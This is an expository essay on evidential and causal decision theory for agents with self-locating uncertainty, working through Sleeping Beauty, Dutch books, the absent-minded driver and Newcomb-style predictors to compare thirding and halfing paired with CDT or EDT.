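# Evidential and causal decision theory with self-locating credences for copied agents

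## The two questions a copied agent faces

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its acts will turn out. In textbook problems, the agent is unsure about the world (a card, a coin, the weather) but knows who and where it is. An agent lacks that knowledge if it may be one of several indistinguishable copies, or if it wakes several times with no memory of having woken before. Such an agent must settle how to set its self-locating credences, which are its degrees of belief about who, where or when it is, and how to choose an act given those credences. The second question requires an assumption about what the copies do when the agent acts.

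Philosophers have often argued about the belief rule on its own. Game theorists encountered the belief rule and the decision rule together in the 1990s, while studying players who forget. Both groups have since judged combinations of the rules by whether they keep an agent from accepting bets that are certain to lose it money. Software, unlike people, can have duplicates. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe one program that many users run at once, where no running copy has access to everything the others know.

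### Sleeping Beauty and her duplicate

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga presented to philosophers in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room shows what day it is. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

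In the copying version, a duplicator replaces the drug. On heads, Beauty wakes alone. On tails, the researchers make a perfect duplicate of her, memories included, and the two wake at the same moment in identical rooms. She might again be in any of three positions, one under heads and two under tails, and her evidence is the same in all of them. The formulas below apply to both versions.

If Sleeping Beauty wakes twice, she keeps the winnings from both awakenings, whereas a duplicate's winnings go to someone else. Results about her bets therefore apply to duplicates only if each copy cares about the others' payoffs as much as its own, a condition that the 2024 essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* states explicitly. Game theory has a precedent for treating separate agents this way. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997)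 cites Isbell's 1957 proposal to interpret a forgetful decision maker as an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions.

### How likely is each position?

Suppose Beauty has a complete description of the world, including how the coin landed, who is in which room, and what each person sees. If the coin landed tails, she still would not know which person in the description she is. Halfers and thirders, the two main camps, both handle this uncertainty by splitting a world's credence evenly among the copies in it. They disagree about how much credence each world should get.

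Three rules matter here, and each gives every world a weight. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the agent's credence in that world. P(W) is the prior probability of a world W, n(W) is the number of copies or awakenings in W that have exactly the agent's present information, and N(W) is the number of observers in W who belong to a chosen group, called the reference class.

| Rule | Weight of world W | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads on then learning that it is Monday |
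|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA), or thirding | P(W) × n(W) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA), reference class of all awakenings | P(W) × n(W) / N(W) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Halfing: SSA with the minimal reference class | P(W) if n(W) is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under SIA the tails world counts double because it contains two awakenings like the present one. The weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails, so heads gets one third. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives the usual defence of this answer, which is that if the experiment is repeated many times, a third of all awakenings follow a toss of heads. Elga reached the same number by a different argument. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night without changing anything of substance. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she is thinking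 about a fair toss still to come and should give heads 1/2. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. All three awakenings must therefore have had equal credence before she learned the day.

The usual defence of one half is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew then that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking.

Under SSA, one reasons as if one were a random draw from the reference class in each world. With a wide class, the credence in heads depends on whom the class includes. If it contains only the awakenings in the experiment, then in either world the whole class has Beauty's evidence, and the credence in heads stays at 1/2. If M other observers who exist however the coin lands are added, the credence becomes (M + 2)/(3M + 4), which is 1/2 when M is zero and approaches 1/3 as M grows. So someone who accepts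 SSA with a wide class can end up close to either camp.

From here on, "halfing" means avoiding that choice by using the smallest possible class, which contains only those who have one's present information. Then N(W) equals n(W), the fraction is always 1, and the rule reduces to eliminating the worlds in which nobody has that information and keeping the prior ratios among the rest. This is also called double halving, because Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on waking and remains 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. David Lewis also defended 1/2 on waking, but he raised it to 2/3 on Monday, which follows by ordinary updating from 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each of the tails awakenings. Instead of updating in the ordinary way at this step, a double halfer applies the rule again to the new information.

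The dispute over beliefs continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines a Beauty who dreams and, while dreaming, has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Being woken today is then evidence for her, and updating on it by principles that Lewis's followers accept lowers her credence in heads below 1/2. With two further assumptions about her dreaming credences, it becomes 1/3.

The methods called "halfing" and "thirding" do not always produce credences of a half and a third. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) works through a variant known as Technicolor Beauty, which adds a second fair coin. This coin decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse, so there are four equally likely worlds. If Beauty wakes and sees red, she can rule out only the world with heads and blue on Monday.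 One of the remaining three worlds has heads, so halfing gives heads a credence of 1/3. SSA with all awakenings in the reference class still gives 1/2, since each tails world has red at only one of its two awakenings and loses half its weight. Many people consider it a mark against halfing that seeing a piece of coloured paper changes Beauty's credence in heads.

Game theorists had the same two main rules before the Sleeping Beauty problem had its name. They draw a decision problem as a tree and group the points that the player cannot tell apart into an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein analysed a tree with one decision point on one side of a chance move and two in sequence on the other, all in one information set, which is Beauty's situation. What they call "consistent" beliefs assign probability 1/3 to each point, while "Z-consistent" beliefs assign 1/2 to the lone point and 1/4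 to each of the others. They used consistency in their analysis but also found Z-consistency reasonable, and said that they had no firm view about which was right.

Tewolde and colleagues call the two rules generalized thirding and generalized double halving. Generalized thirding divides the probability of reaching a given point by the expected number of visits to the information set, a number that can exceed one. Generalized double halving divides the probability of a whole course of events by the probability of visiting the set at least once. Beauty's expected number of awakenings is 3/2, so generalized thirding gives heads a probability of (1/2)/(3/2), or one third. Her probability of waking at least once is 1, so generalized double halving gives heads (1/2)/1, or one half.

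### Do the copies choose together?

Newcomb's problem is the usual illustration of the choice between evidential and causal decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so can expect to find the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking the open one adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

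For copied agents the dispute comes down to whether an agent may treat its choice now as settling what its indistinguishable copies choose.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that, taken as evidence, leads it to expect the best outcome. An exact copy with the same information will reason in the same way, so an agent following EDT assumes that every such copy does whatever it does now. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose own effects are best in expectation, holding fixed what the other copies do. Suppose Beauty will wake twice and plans to press the right-hand button each time, but now considers pressing the left one. If she follows CDT, she compares pressing right twice with pressing each button once, whereas if she follows EDT, she compares pressing right twice with pressing left twice.

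Tewolde and colleagues define an evidential departure as one that replaces the plan at every point in the information set, and a causal departure as one that replaces it only at the current point. Because the agent cannot tell the points apart, a causal departure can produce a pattern of acts that no plan made beforehand could have prescribed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the causal definition to games with several players. Tewolde and colleagues also show that if no course of play visits the same information set twice, CDT and EDT coincide, and so do the two rules for belief.

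Copies can also enter a problem that does not seem to contain any. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suppose that a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy works by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the closed box at random, with even chances. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. An agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, so the problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Halfing gives a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and thirding gives 1/3. This probability matters especially to a causal theorist, because a simulated agent's choice causes the box to be full or empty.

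### Bets that lose either way

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. The book is diachronic if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. All the books that matter for Sleeping Beauty are diachronic, typically with one bet on Sunday and another on waking. An agent who is open to a Dutch book is supposed to have attitudes that fit together badly, since the agent could have foreseen the loss without learning anything about the coin.

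The loss reveals such a fault only if the bookmaker uses no information that the agent lacks. A bookmaker can easily break this rule when the agent does not know what day it is, as in one attempt to trap the thirder.

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and she will accept a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. On waking as a thirder, her credence in heads is 1/3, and she will accept a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. (Both bets break even in expectation by her current credence, so adding a penny to each would make them attractive.) If she takes each bet once, she loses 5 overall however the coin lands, but the bookmaker can guarantee this only if she is misinformed about his scheme. To sell her the waking bet only once, he must skip Tuesday, which requires knowing what day it is. If he instead offers the bet at every awakening and the coin lands tails,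 she wins 10 twice and finishes 5 ahead. If she knows that he comes only on Mondays, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she declines the bet.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed enforcing fairness by putting the bookmaker to sleep too, with the same drug and on the same schedule as Beauty. The bookmaker then has to offer the same bet every time they wake. Only the Dutch books that such a bookmaker could run count against a pairing of rules.

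### The absent-minded driver

Bets test an agent one offer at a time. We can also test whether an agent will carry out a good plan. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who sits in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit off the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which of the two it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

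Since the exits look the same to him, his plan cannot treat them differently. "Always exit" is worth 0 and "always continue" is worth 1. Deciding between those two plans by a coin toss in the bar would only average the two figures. What helps is to randomise afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

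0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. So the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at every exit. Tossing a coin at each exit does almost as well, with an expected payoff of 1.25. Under the best plan, he gets home on two trips in nine and ends up at the motel on four in nine.

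Tewolde and colleagues define the ex ante optimal policy as the plan that maximises expected payoff from the start of the game, among plans that prescribe the same probabilities at points the agent cannot tell apart. It is a natural standard for judging a pairing of a decision theory with a rule for self-locating credences, because it requires no such credences itself. The driver, for example, knows where he is when he plans in the bar.

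When the driver reaches an exit, he no longer knows which exit he is at, and some combinations of a belief rule and a decision theory then give him a reason to abandon his plan. A policy is stable if an agent who is in the situation and expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. Ideally, the ex ante optimal policy would be stable, but whether it is depends on both the driver's beliefs and his decision theory. *Sleeping Newcomb* (Cremin, 2026) compares the conflict between planning and thirder reasoning on the spot with the conflict in Newcomb's problem, and finds that the freedom to randomise always resolves it for a single agent.

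### Four pairings

A copied agent can combine either of two rules for belief with either of two rules for choice, and one simple bet distinguishes the four combinations. At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her a if the coin landed heads and loses her b if it landed tails. On Sunday, she can calculate the expected value of always accepting. She would win once if the coin lands heads and lose twice if it lands tails, so the expected value is (a − 2b)/2, and always accepting is a good plan when a is more than 2b.

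On waking, a causal theorist counts the loss under tails as b, since only the present bet is up to her. An evidential theorist counts it as 2b, since she expects to accept at both awakenings or at neither. A thirder gives tails twice the credence of heads, and a halfer gives them equal credence. The second tails awakening can therefore affect the bet's expected value through either the credence or the stakes, which Conitzer gives as the reason that a thirder using CDT and a halfer using EDT make the same bets. A thirder using EDT counts that awakening twice, and a halfer using CDT does not count it at all.

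| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| **SIA (thirding)** | accepts when a > 2b, as planned on Sunday | accepts only when a > 4b |
| **Halfing** | accepts whenever a > b | accepts when a > 2b, as planned on Sunday |

If all the copies have the same information, no fair bookmaker can Dutch-book an agent who combines CDT with thirding or EDT with halfing, and the ex ante optimal policy is stable under both combinations. An agent who combines CDT with halfing or EDT with thirding can be sold a set of bets by a fair bookmaker that loses money however the coin lands.

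## Causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption

A causal decision theorist counts only the present bet, so an extra awakening can affect her choice only through her credences. Thirding gives the extra awakening weight in those credences. The case for combining CDT with thirding is that this weight exactly compensates for the bets CDT leaves out, both in Beauty's case and in a much wider range of problems.

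### Hitchcock's Dutch book

In 2004 Hitchcock published a Dutch book against causal theorists who are halfers. Conitzer describes it as a sale of tickets. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another ticket, which costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. Her net gains are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
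| Sunday ticket | −15 | +15 |
| Monday ticket | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday ticket | none, since she sleeps through | −10 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−5** |

The bookmaker could do all this while sleeping and waking on Beauty's own schedule, because he makes the same offer at every awakening.

A causal halfer values the waking ticket at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0, so she is indifferent to it. If the bookmaker takes 1 off the price of every ticket, she strictly prefers to buy each one, and she still loses 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A causal thirder values the same ticket at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 ≈ −3.33, so she declines it and keeps only the Sunday ticket, which is a fair gamble.

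The waking tickets cause the loss. Someone who buys one at every awakening wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails, so the plan's expected value on Sunday is −5. The Sunday ticket has an expected value of zero and only moves money between the two outcomes, which makes the expected loss of 5 certain.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described the losing part of this Dutch book in 1997. They imagined a player in Beauty's position who holds halfer beliefs and can take a bet that wins $1.10 if she is at the lone decision point and loses $1 otherwise. She accepts every time, so she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. They called this "a sort of 'money pump'", although she comes out ahead half the time. Adding a fair bet of $1.55 on tails beforehand would complete the Dutch book, leaving her 45 cents down either way. With thirder beliefs, she values the original bet at −$0.30 and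 refuses it.

A bookmaker can do the same with any waking bet that has a negative value on Sunday, if he can get Beauty to accept it. A causal thirder never does, because she accepts only waking bets that, judged on Sunday, are worth taking every time. If every bet she accepts has a Sunday value of zero or more, so does the whole collection, which therefore can't lose money on both heads and tails. Conitzer credits Rachael Briggs with the general proof, published in 2010, which also covers evidential halfers and implicitly assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

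### Games whose payoffs add up

The causal thirder does not need that assumption. Conitzer proved a theorem about additive games, which are decision problems that meet two conditions. Beauty's acts must not affect how often she wakes or what information she has when she does. Switching from one act to another at a given awakening must also change her total payoff by the same amount, whatever she does at the other awakenings. Her total payoff is then a sum of separate amounts, one for each awakening, plus a constant that she cannot influence.

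A thirder who applies CDT at each awakening maximises her ex ante expected payoff in every additive game, but a causal halfer fails to do so in some.

The proof compares the weight an awakening has in Beauty's planning on Sunday with the weight it has when she wakes. On Sunday, whatever her act at an awakening in world W adds to her total is weighted by P(W), the prior probability of W. When she wakes as a thirder, she gives W a credence proportional to P(W) × n(W), where n(W) is the number of awakenings in W that share her present information, and splits it evenly among them. The n(W) cancels, so each awakening has a credence proportional to P(W). The two weights therefore differ only by a common divisor that does not depend on what she does, so the act that looks best on waking also contributes most to the plan.

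A halfer starts with P(W) alone and divides it among the awakenings in W, so each awakening has a credence proportional to P(W)/n(W), which is too little when W has many awakenings. Conitzer illustrates the problem with a choice between two buttons. At each awakening, Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Sunday of always pressing it | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2 |
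| Causal halfer's value on waking | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Causal thirder's value on waking | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 |

The halfer presses Left and gives up half a unit in expectation. The loss grows with the number of copies. Suppose tails led to 100 awakenings, and at every awakening Beauty could take a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The causal halfer would value the bet at 4.5 and accept every time. She would win 10 on heads and lose 100 on tails, an expected loss of 45. The causal thirder, whose credence in heads would be 1/101, would refuse.

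The proof applies to each state of information separately, so it also covers variants in which Beauty sees different colours on different days. A causal theorist who sees red does not need to decide whether her choice is evidence of what she would do on seeing blue.

It follows that Beauty is immune to Dutch books if she maximises her expected payoff. She could refuse every bet and finish with zero, so maximising cannot leave her with a set of bets that is sure to lose. Conitzer gives three conditions for this result. Beauty must learn in advance which bets she will face in which circumstances, and remember it. Her betting must not affect her later awakenings or the outcomes of other bets. The bookmaker must offer the same bet at awakenings she cannot tell apart.

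The restriction to additive games excludes a good deal, including games in which the best act at one awakening depends on what Beauty does at the others. In those games she has to coordinate with selves she cannot remember or contact, and a causal theorist can fail at this even when nobody disputes her credences. Conitzer suspects that the theorem extends somewhat further but finds it hard to extend. For example, if an act could improve Beauty's information at later awakenings, part of its value would come from what she did with that information, and these indirect benefits need not be additive even when the direct payoffs are.

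### The driver at the exit

The absent-minded driver's problem is not additive. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he never reaches the second, so what he does affects how often he has to choose. CDT with thirding nevertheless supports his best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability *p* whenever he reaches an exit. He is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*, so he expects to face 1 + *p* exits. As a thirder, he has credence 1/(1 + *p*) that he is at the first exit and *p*/(1 + *p*) that he is at the second. As a causal theorist, he compares continuing with exiting, assuming that he will continue with probability *p* at any other exit.

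| Act now | Payoff if this is the first exit | Payoff if this is the second exit | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 4*p*/(1 + *p*) |
| Continue | 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* | 1 | (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*) |

The two expected payoffs are equal when 4*p* = 4 − 2*p*, so *p* = 2/3. If he expects to continue less often than that, continuing looks better, and if he expects to continue more often, leaving looks better. The best plan is therefore his only stable policy. When he follows it, his credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5 and he expects a payoff of 8/5 from either act, as Piccione and Rubinstein calculate.

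At the exit he expects 8/5, more than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, although he has learned nothing encouraging about the trip. His expectation is higher because thirding counts a trip once for each exit he reaches, and trips that reach the second exit go better on average. This inflates the value of both acts equally, so it does not affect his choice.

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the example as a paradox, because a driver who reconsiders his whole plan at an exit will want to change it. To avoid the paradox, they treated the driver at each exit as a separate self who takes the behaviour of his "twin-self" as given. This approach, which they developed in discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, amounts to CDT. But they thought it was also natural for the driver to assume that whatever he decides now, he would decide again at another exit, and they considered neither assumption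 valid in every case.

A causal halfer does worse in the same situation. The trip includes both exits with probability *p*, and otherwise only the first. If he splits his credence evenly between the exits in the longer trip, his credence that he is at the first exit is 1 − *p*/2. If he sets out with the best plan, this credence is 2/3. He then values leaving at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he departs from the plan. He would be indifferent only if his credence were 3/5.

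At the policy he settles on, the value of leaving, 2*p*, equals the value of continuing, (1 − *p*/2)(4 − 3*p*) + *p*/2. This simplifies to 1.5*p*² − 6.5*p* + 4 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.743. He continues too often because he is too confident that he has not yet passed the first exit. His expected payoff is about 1.316 instead of 1.333. The loss is small because the payoff curve is almost flat near its peak, but it shows that the halfer's problem also arises outside betting.

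### Why the best plan is always stable

When the driver planned his trip in the bar, the slope of his expected payoff was 4 − 6*p*. In the table above, the advantage of continuing over leaving is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), which is the same slope divided by the expected number of exits. Tewolde and colleagues give the general form of this relation as a lemma:

slope of ex ante expected utility in the probability of an act = expected number of visits to the information set × expected utility of that act for a causal thirder.

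(The lemma treats the probability of each act as a separate variable. For the driver, with *c* for the probability of continuing and *e* for the probability of leaving, the expected payoff is 4*ce* + *c*². Its slopes are 4*e* + 2*c* and 4*c*. Dividing them by 1 + *p* gives the two expected payoffs in the table.)

To see why the lemma holds, suppose an agent raises the probability of some act by a small amount ε at every point in an information set. The effect on her expected payoff is very nearly the sum of the effects of making the change at each point alone. Two changes interact only if both take effect in the same course of events, which has probability of order ε² and is negligible when ε is small. A causal theorist considers exactly these one-point changes. Each contributes to the sum in proportion to the probability of reaching that point, and a thirder's credence in being there is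 proportional to the same probability. A causal thirder who considers only a single act therefore correctly evaluates a small change in the whole policy.

No small shift of probability from one act to another can improve the expected payoff of the ex ante optimal policy. By the lemma, a causal thirder who expects to follow that policy therefore sees no gain in departing from it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for every finite decision problem with a single player, whether or not the payoffs are additive. Because the argument concerns only small shifts, a causal thirder can also see no gain in departing from a policy that is far from the best.

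The lemma also helps with computing policies. Tewolde and colleagues show that the causal thirder's stable policies are exactly those that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, for ex ante utility. A programmer can therefore look for a stable policy with gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. Finding the ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, but finding an approximately stable one is easier in many familiar games, including the driver's and Beauty's. In these games the task belongs to a class of local-search problems that cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

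Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives a version of the result for agents that respond only to what they currently observe. A memoryless Cartesian environment has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a set of observations, an initial state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that was best before it observed anything. Taylor's local condition is, roughly, that a policy maximises expected utility for an agent who uses CDT with SIA probabilities. Every globally optimal policy meets this condition, but so do some policies that are not optimal. An agent who updates on her observations and considers only the effects of her present act can therefore still endorse the plan she would have chosen without updating.

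### From copies to predictors

In the cases so far, only the agent's own copies have acted as she does. Newcomb's problem has a predictor instead. The usual causal argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent knows the boxes in front of her are real. Cooper and colleagues examine what happens if she doubts this. In the simplest case, the predictor always runs a perfect simulation of her.

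Suppose she has credence 1/2 that she is the simulation. If she is, taking only the closed box gains the real agent $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so a causal theorist takes one box, provided that she would care about the real agent's winnings even if she were simulated. The slope lemma holds here too. She makes the choice twice, and 2 × $499,500 is $999,000, which is exactly how much more the one-box plan earns.

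The predictor with 75% accuracy, who tosses a coin and runs a simulation only on tails, provides a test of the belief rules. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, so the advantage of taking one box is about $332,667. She makes the choice 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000. This is also the difference between the expected payoffs of planning to take one box ($750,000) and planning to take both ($251,000).

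A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, which is still high enough for a causal halfer to take only the closed box when the open box holds $1,000. If the open box instead holds $400,000, the one-box plan is worth $750,000 and the two-box plan $650,000. The causal thirder still favours one-boxing, by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667. For the causal halfer, the same difference is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, or −$50,000, so the halfer takes both boxes.

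Many predictors do not run simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, because whether she could be some entity should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If she believes that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. They then ask whether this approach can handle every problem in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy.

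Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. Dorothea chooses once whether to cooperate. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. In one version, Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. The story involves no simulations, but this formula gives exactly the probability that would result if Theodora, each time she woke, ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6.

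That model has six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder has credence 6/7 that she is simulated. The ex ante optimal policy, cooperating with probability about 0.88, is then stable under CDT. An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence can be written as a polynomial in the act probabilities with no negative coefficients. In another version of the story, the formula contains a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it.

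To cover such cases, Cooper and colleagues define a belief rule called generalised generalised thirding. The agent's credence that she is a given twin or predictor is proportional to the expected number of times it acts, multiplied by a weight for how strongly its behaviour responds to a small change in her policy. She also needs a rule for translating her act into the act of the twin or predictor. They prove that if the response is differentiable (it changes smoothly with her policy), every ex ante optimal policy is stable under CDT with these credences.

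The 75% predictor illustrates the rule without a coin or simulation. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the closed box with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*. Under one permissible weight, her credence that she is the prediction is 1/2. She assumes that if she is, choosing one box raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. The advantage of one box is then 1/2 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500. There are now two choices, so the plan's advantage is again 2 × $249,500 = $499,000.

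This flexibility is also a reason for doubt. For the same predictor with the same accuracy, her credence was 1/3 in one model and 1/2 in the other, and infinitely many other weights would also work. It is hard to see these numbers as measuring how likely she is to be the prediction. Cooper and colleagues openly aim to find beliefs that justify good policies. Their rule also permits credence in positions that the agent's evidence seems to exclude. For example, Dorothea knows her own name, but she has to take seriously the idea that she exists in Theodora's deliberations.

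A strict causal theorist may also reject Cooper and colleagues' standard of success, which measures ex ante value evidentially, by what the agent can expect given that she has a certain policy. If a predictor had based its prediction on her DNA at birth, a causal theorist who ignored the possibility that she was simulated would, at every later point in her life, plan to take both boxes. For such a theorist, the argument for taking one box depends entirely on the claim that she might be the predictor's simulation.

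### Where no self-locating belief helps

The driver has a stable policy only because he can randomise. If he expected always to leave, he would be sure that he was at the first exit, and would expect a payoff of 4 from continuing just this once. If he expected always to continue, his expected payoff would be 2 from leaving and 1 from continuing.

Copies must also randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. A predictor simulates her beforehand and puts $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation can randomise separately, picking a box at random yields an expected profit of 50 cents. If their random choices always match, as they would if both used the same random seed, she can never pick the full box, and the best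 plan is to take neither. But this plan is unstable because an agent who expects to follow it believes that the $3 is in a random box, so paying $1 for either box looks profitable if she is real and makes no difference if she is simulated.

The extension to predictors also fails if a predictor's response is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who has poisoned an agent's bottle of wine if there was any positive probability that she would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

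Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it gains her 1. If she is the prediction, deciding to drink would poison the wine, but nobody would be harmed, because the real agent will not drink it. Any credence in being the real agent therefore gives her a reason to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that every theory of self-locating belief fails here if it meets two modest requirements. The theory must give some credence to being an exact copy of oneself that is sure to exist or might exist, and must treat one's act as making that copy's act more likely. It must also give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

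The harm occurs only if the predictor poisons the wine and the agent drinks it. In the proof of the slope lemma, the combination of two such changes was negligible because each had only a small probability. Here even the slightest chance of drinking makes the poisoning certain, so the combination matters as much as either change alone. A causal theorist who considers one change at a time overlooks the combination.

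## Evidential decision theory with halfing

An evidential decision theorist expects every copy with her information to choose as she does, so she weighs such changes together rather than one at a time. Extra copies already raise the stakes of her choice, and under halfing her credences don't depend on how many copies there are.

### Declining the second ticket

Frank Arntzenius observed in 2002, two years before Hitchcock published his Dutch book, that a halfer takes the losing bets only if she is also a causal decision theorist. In 2008, as Conitzer recounts, Kai Draper and Joel Pust used this point to show that Hitchcock's Dutch book does not work against an evidential halfer.

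Hitchcock's waking ticket wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. An evidential halfer counts the loss on tails twice and values buying it at

1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5,

which is also what the plan of always buying is worth on Sunday. She declines and keeps only the fair ticket from Sunday.

Arntzenius had argued by analogy with a prisoner's dilemma. Briggs's doctoral thesis, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), which includes an early version of the 2010 paper on Beauty, replaced the analogy with a full calculation of expected values. The calculation requires that Beauty is certain she would choose the same way at both awakenings, and that her choice gives her no evidence about how the coin landed. Given both assumptions, an evidential halfer's betting odds differ from her credences.

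In a 2008 post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this arithmetic but still thinks a halfer should follow CDT. In his version, the waking bet wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. An evidential halfer values it at −$10 and refuses. A causal halfer accepts because accepting is $10 better than refusing, whatever she does on the other day. A further bet on tails then turns her expected loss into a sure loss of $5.

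Schwarz thinks Beauty is right to accept. Suppose two clones play a game with the same payoffs, and each can control only her own move. Causal clones lose $5 each, while evidential clones gain $5 on average. But a causal player with an evidential partner would average $15, so Schwarz attributes the causal clones' loss to their being paired with each other and finds no inconsistency in their attitudes. This is the standard causal defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It does not remove the conflict with Beauty's plans, since on Sunday she would pay to wake up as a different kind of reasoner.

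*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same case and defends a credence of one half. It answers Hitchcock by rejecting CDT for this problem, arguing that Beauty's choice today also settles how she plays on the other day.

### A Dutch book against the evidential thirder

If an evidential theorist becomes a thirder, a bookmaker can exploit her by reversing the bets. In Briggs's set of bets, *e* is a small positive amount that makes each bet attractive.

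| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2*e* | −15 + *e* |
| Monday bet | −20 + *e* | 5 + *e* |
| Tuesday bet | none, since she sleeps through | 5 + *e* |
| **Total** | **−5 + 3*e*** | **−5 + 3*e*** |

On Sunday, her credence in heads is 1/2, so the first bet is worth 3*e*/2 to her and she accepts it. When she wakes, she gives tails a credence of 2/3 and also assumes that under tails she wins twice. She values the waking bet at

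1/3 × (−20 + *e*) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + *e*) = 5*e*/3,

and accepts again. She loses 5 − 3*e* however the coin landed. If *e* is 10 cents, for example, she thinks that the waking bet is worth about 17 cents and ends up $4.70 poorer. The bookmaker plays fair, since he offers the same bet at every awakening.

An evidential halfer values the waking bet at −5 + 1.5*e*, and a causal thirder values it at about −3.33 + *e*, so both refuse it. Only the evidential thirder expects a gain, because she counts the Tuesday awakening twice.

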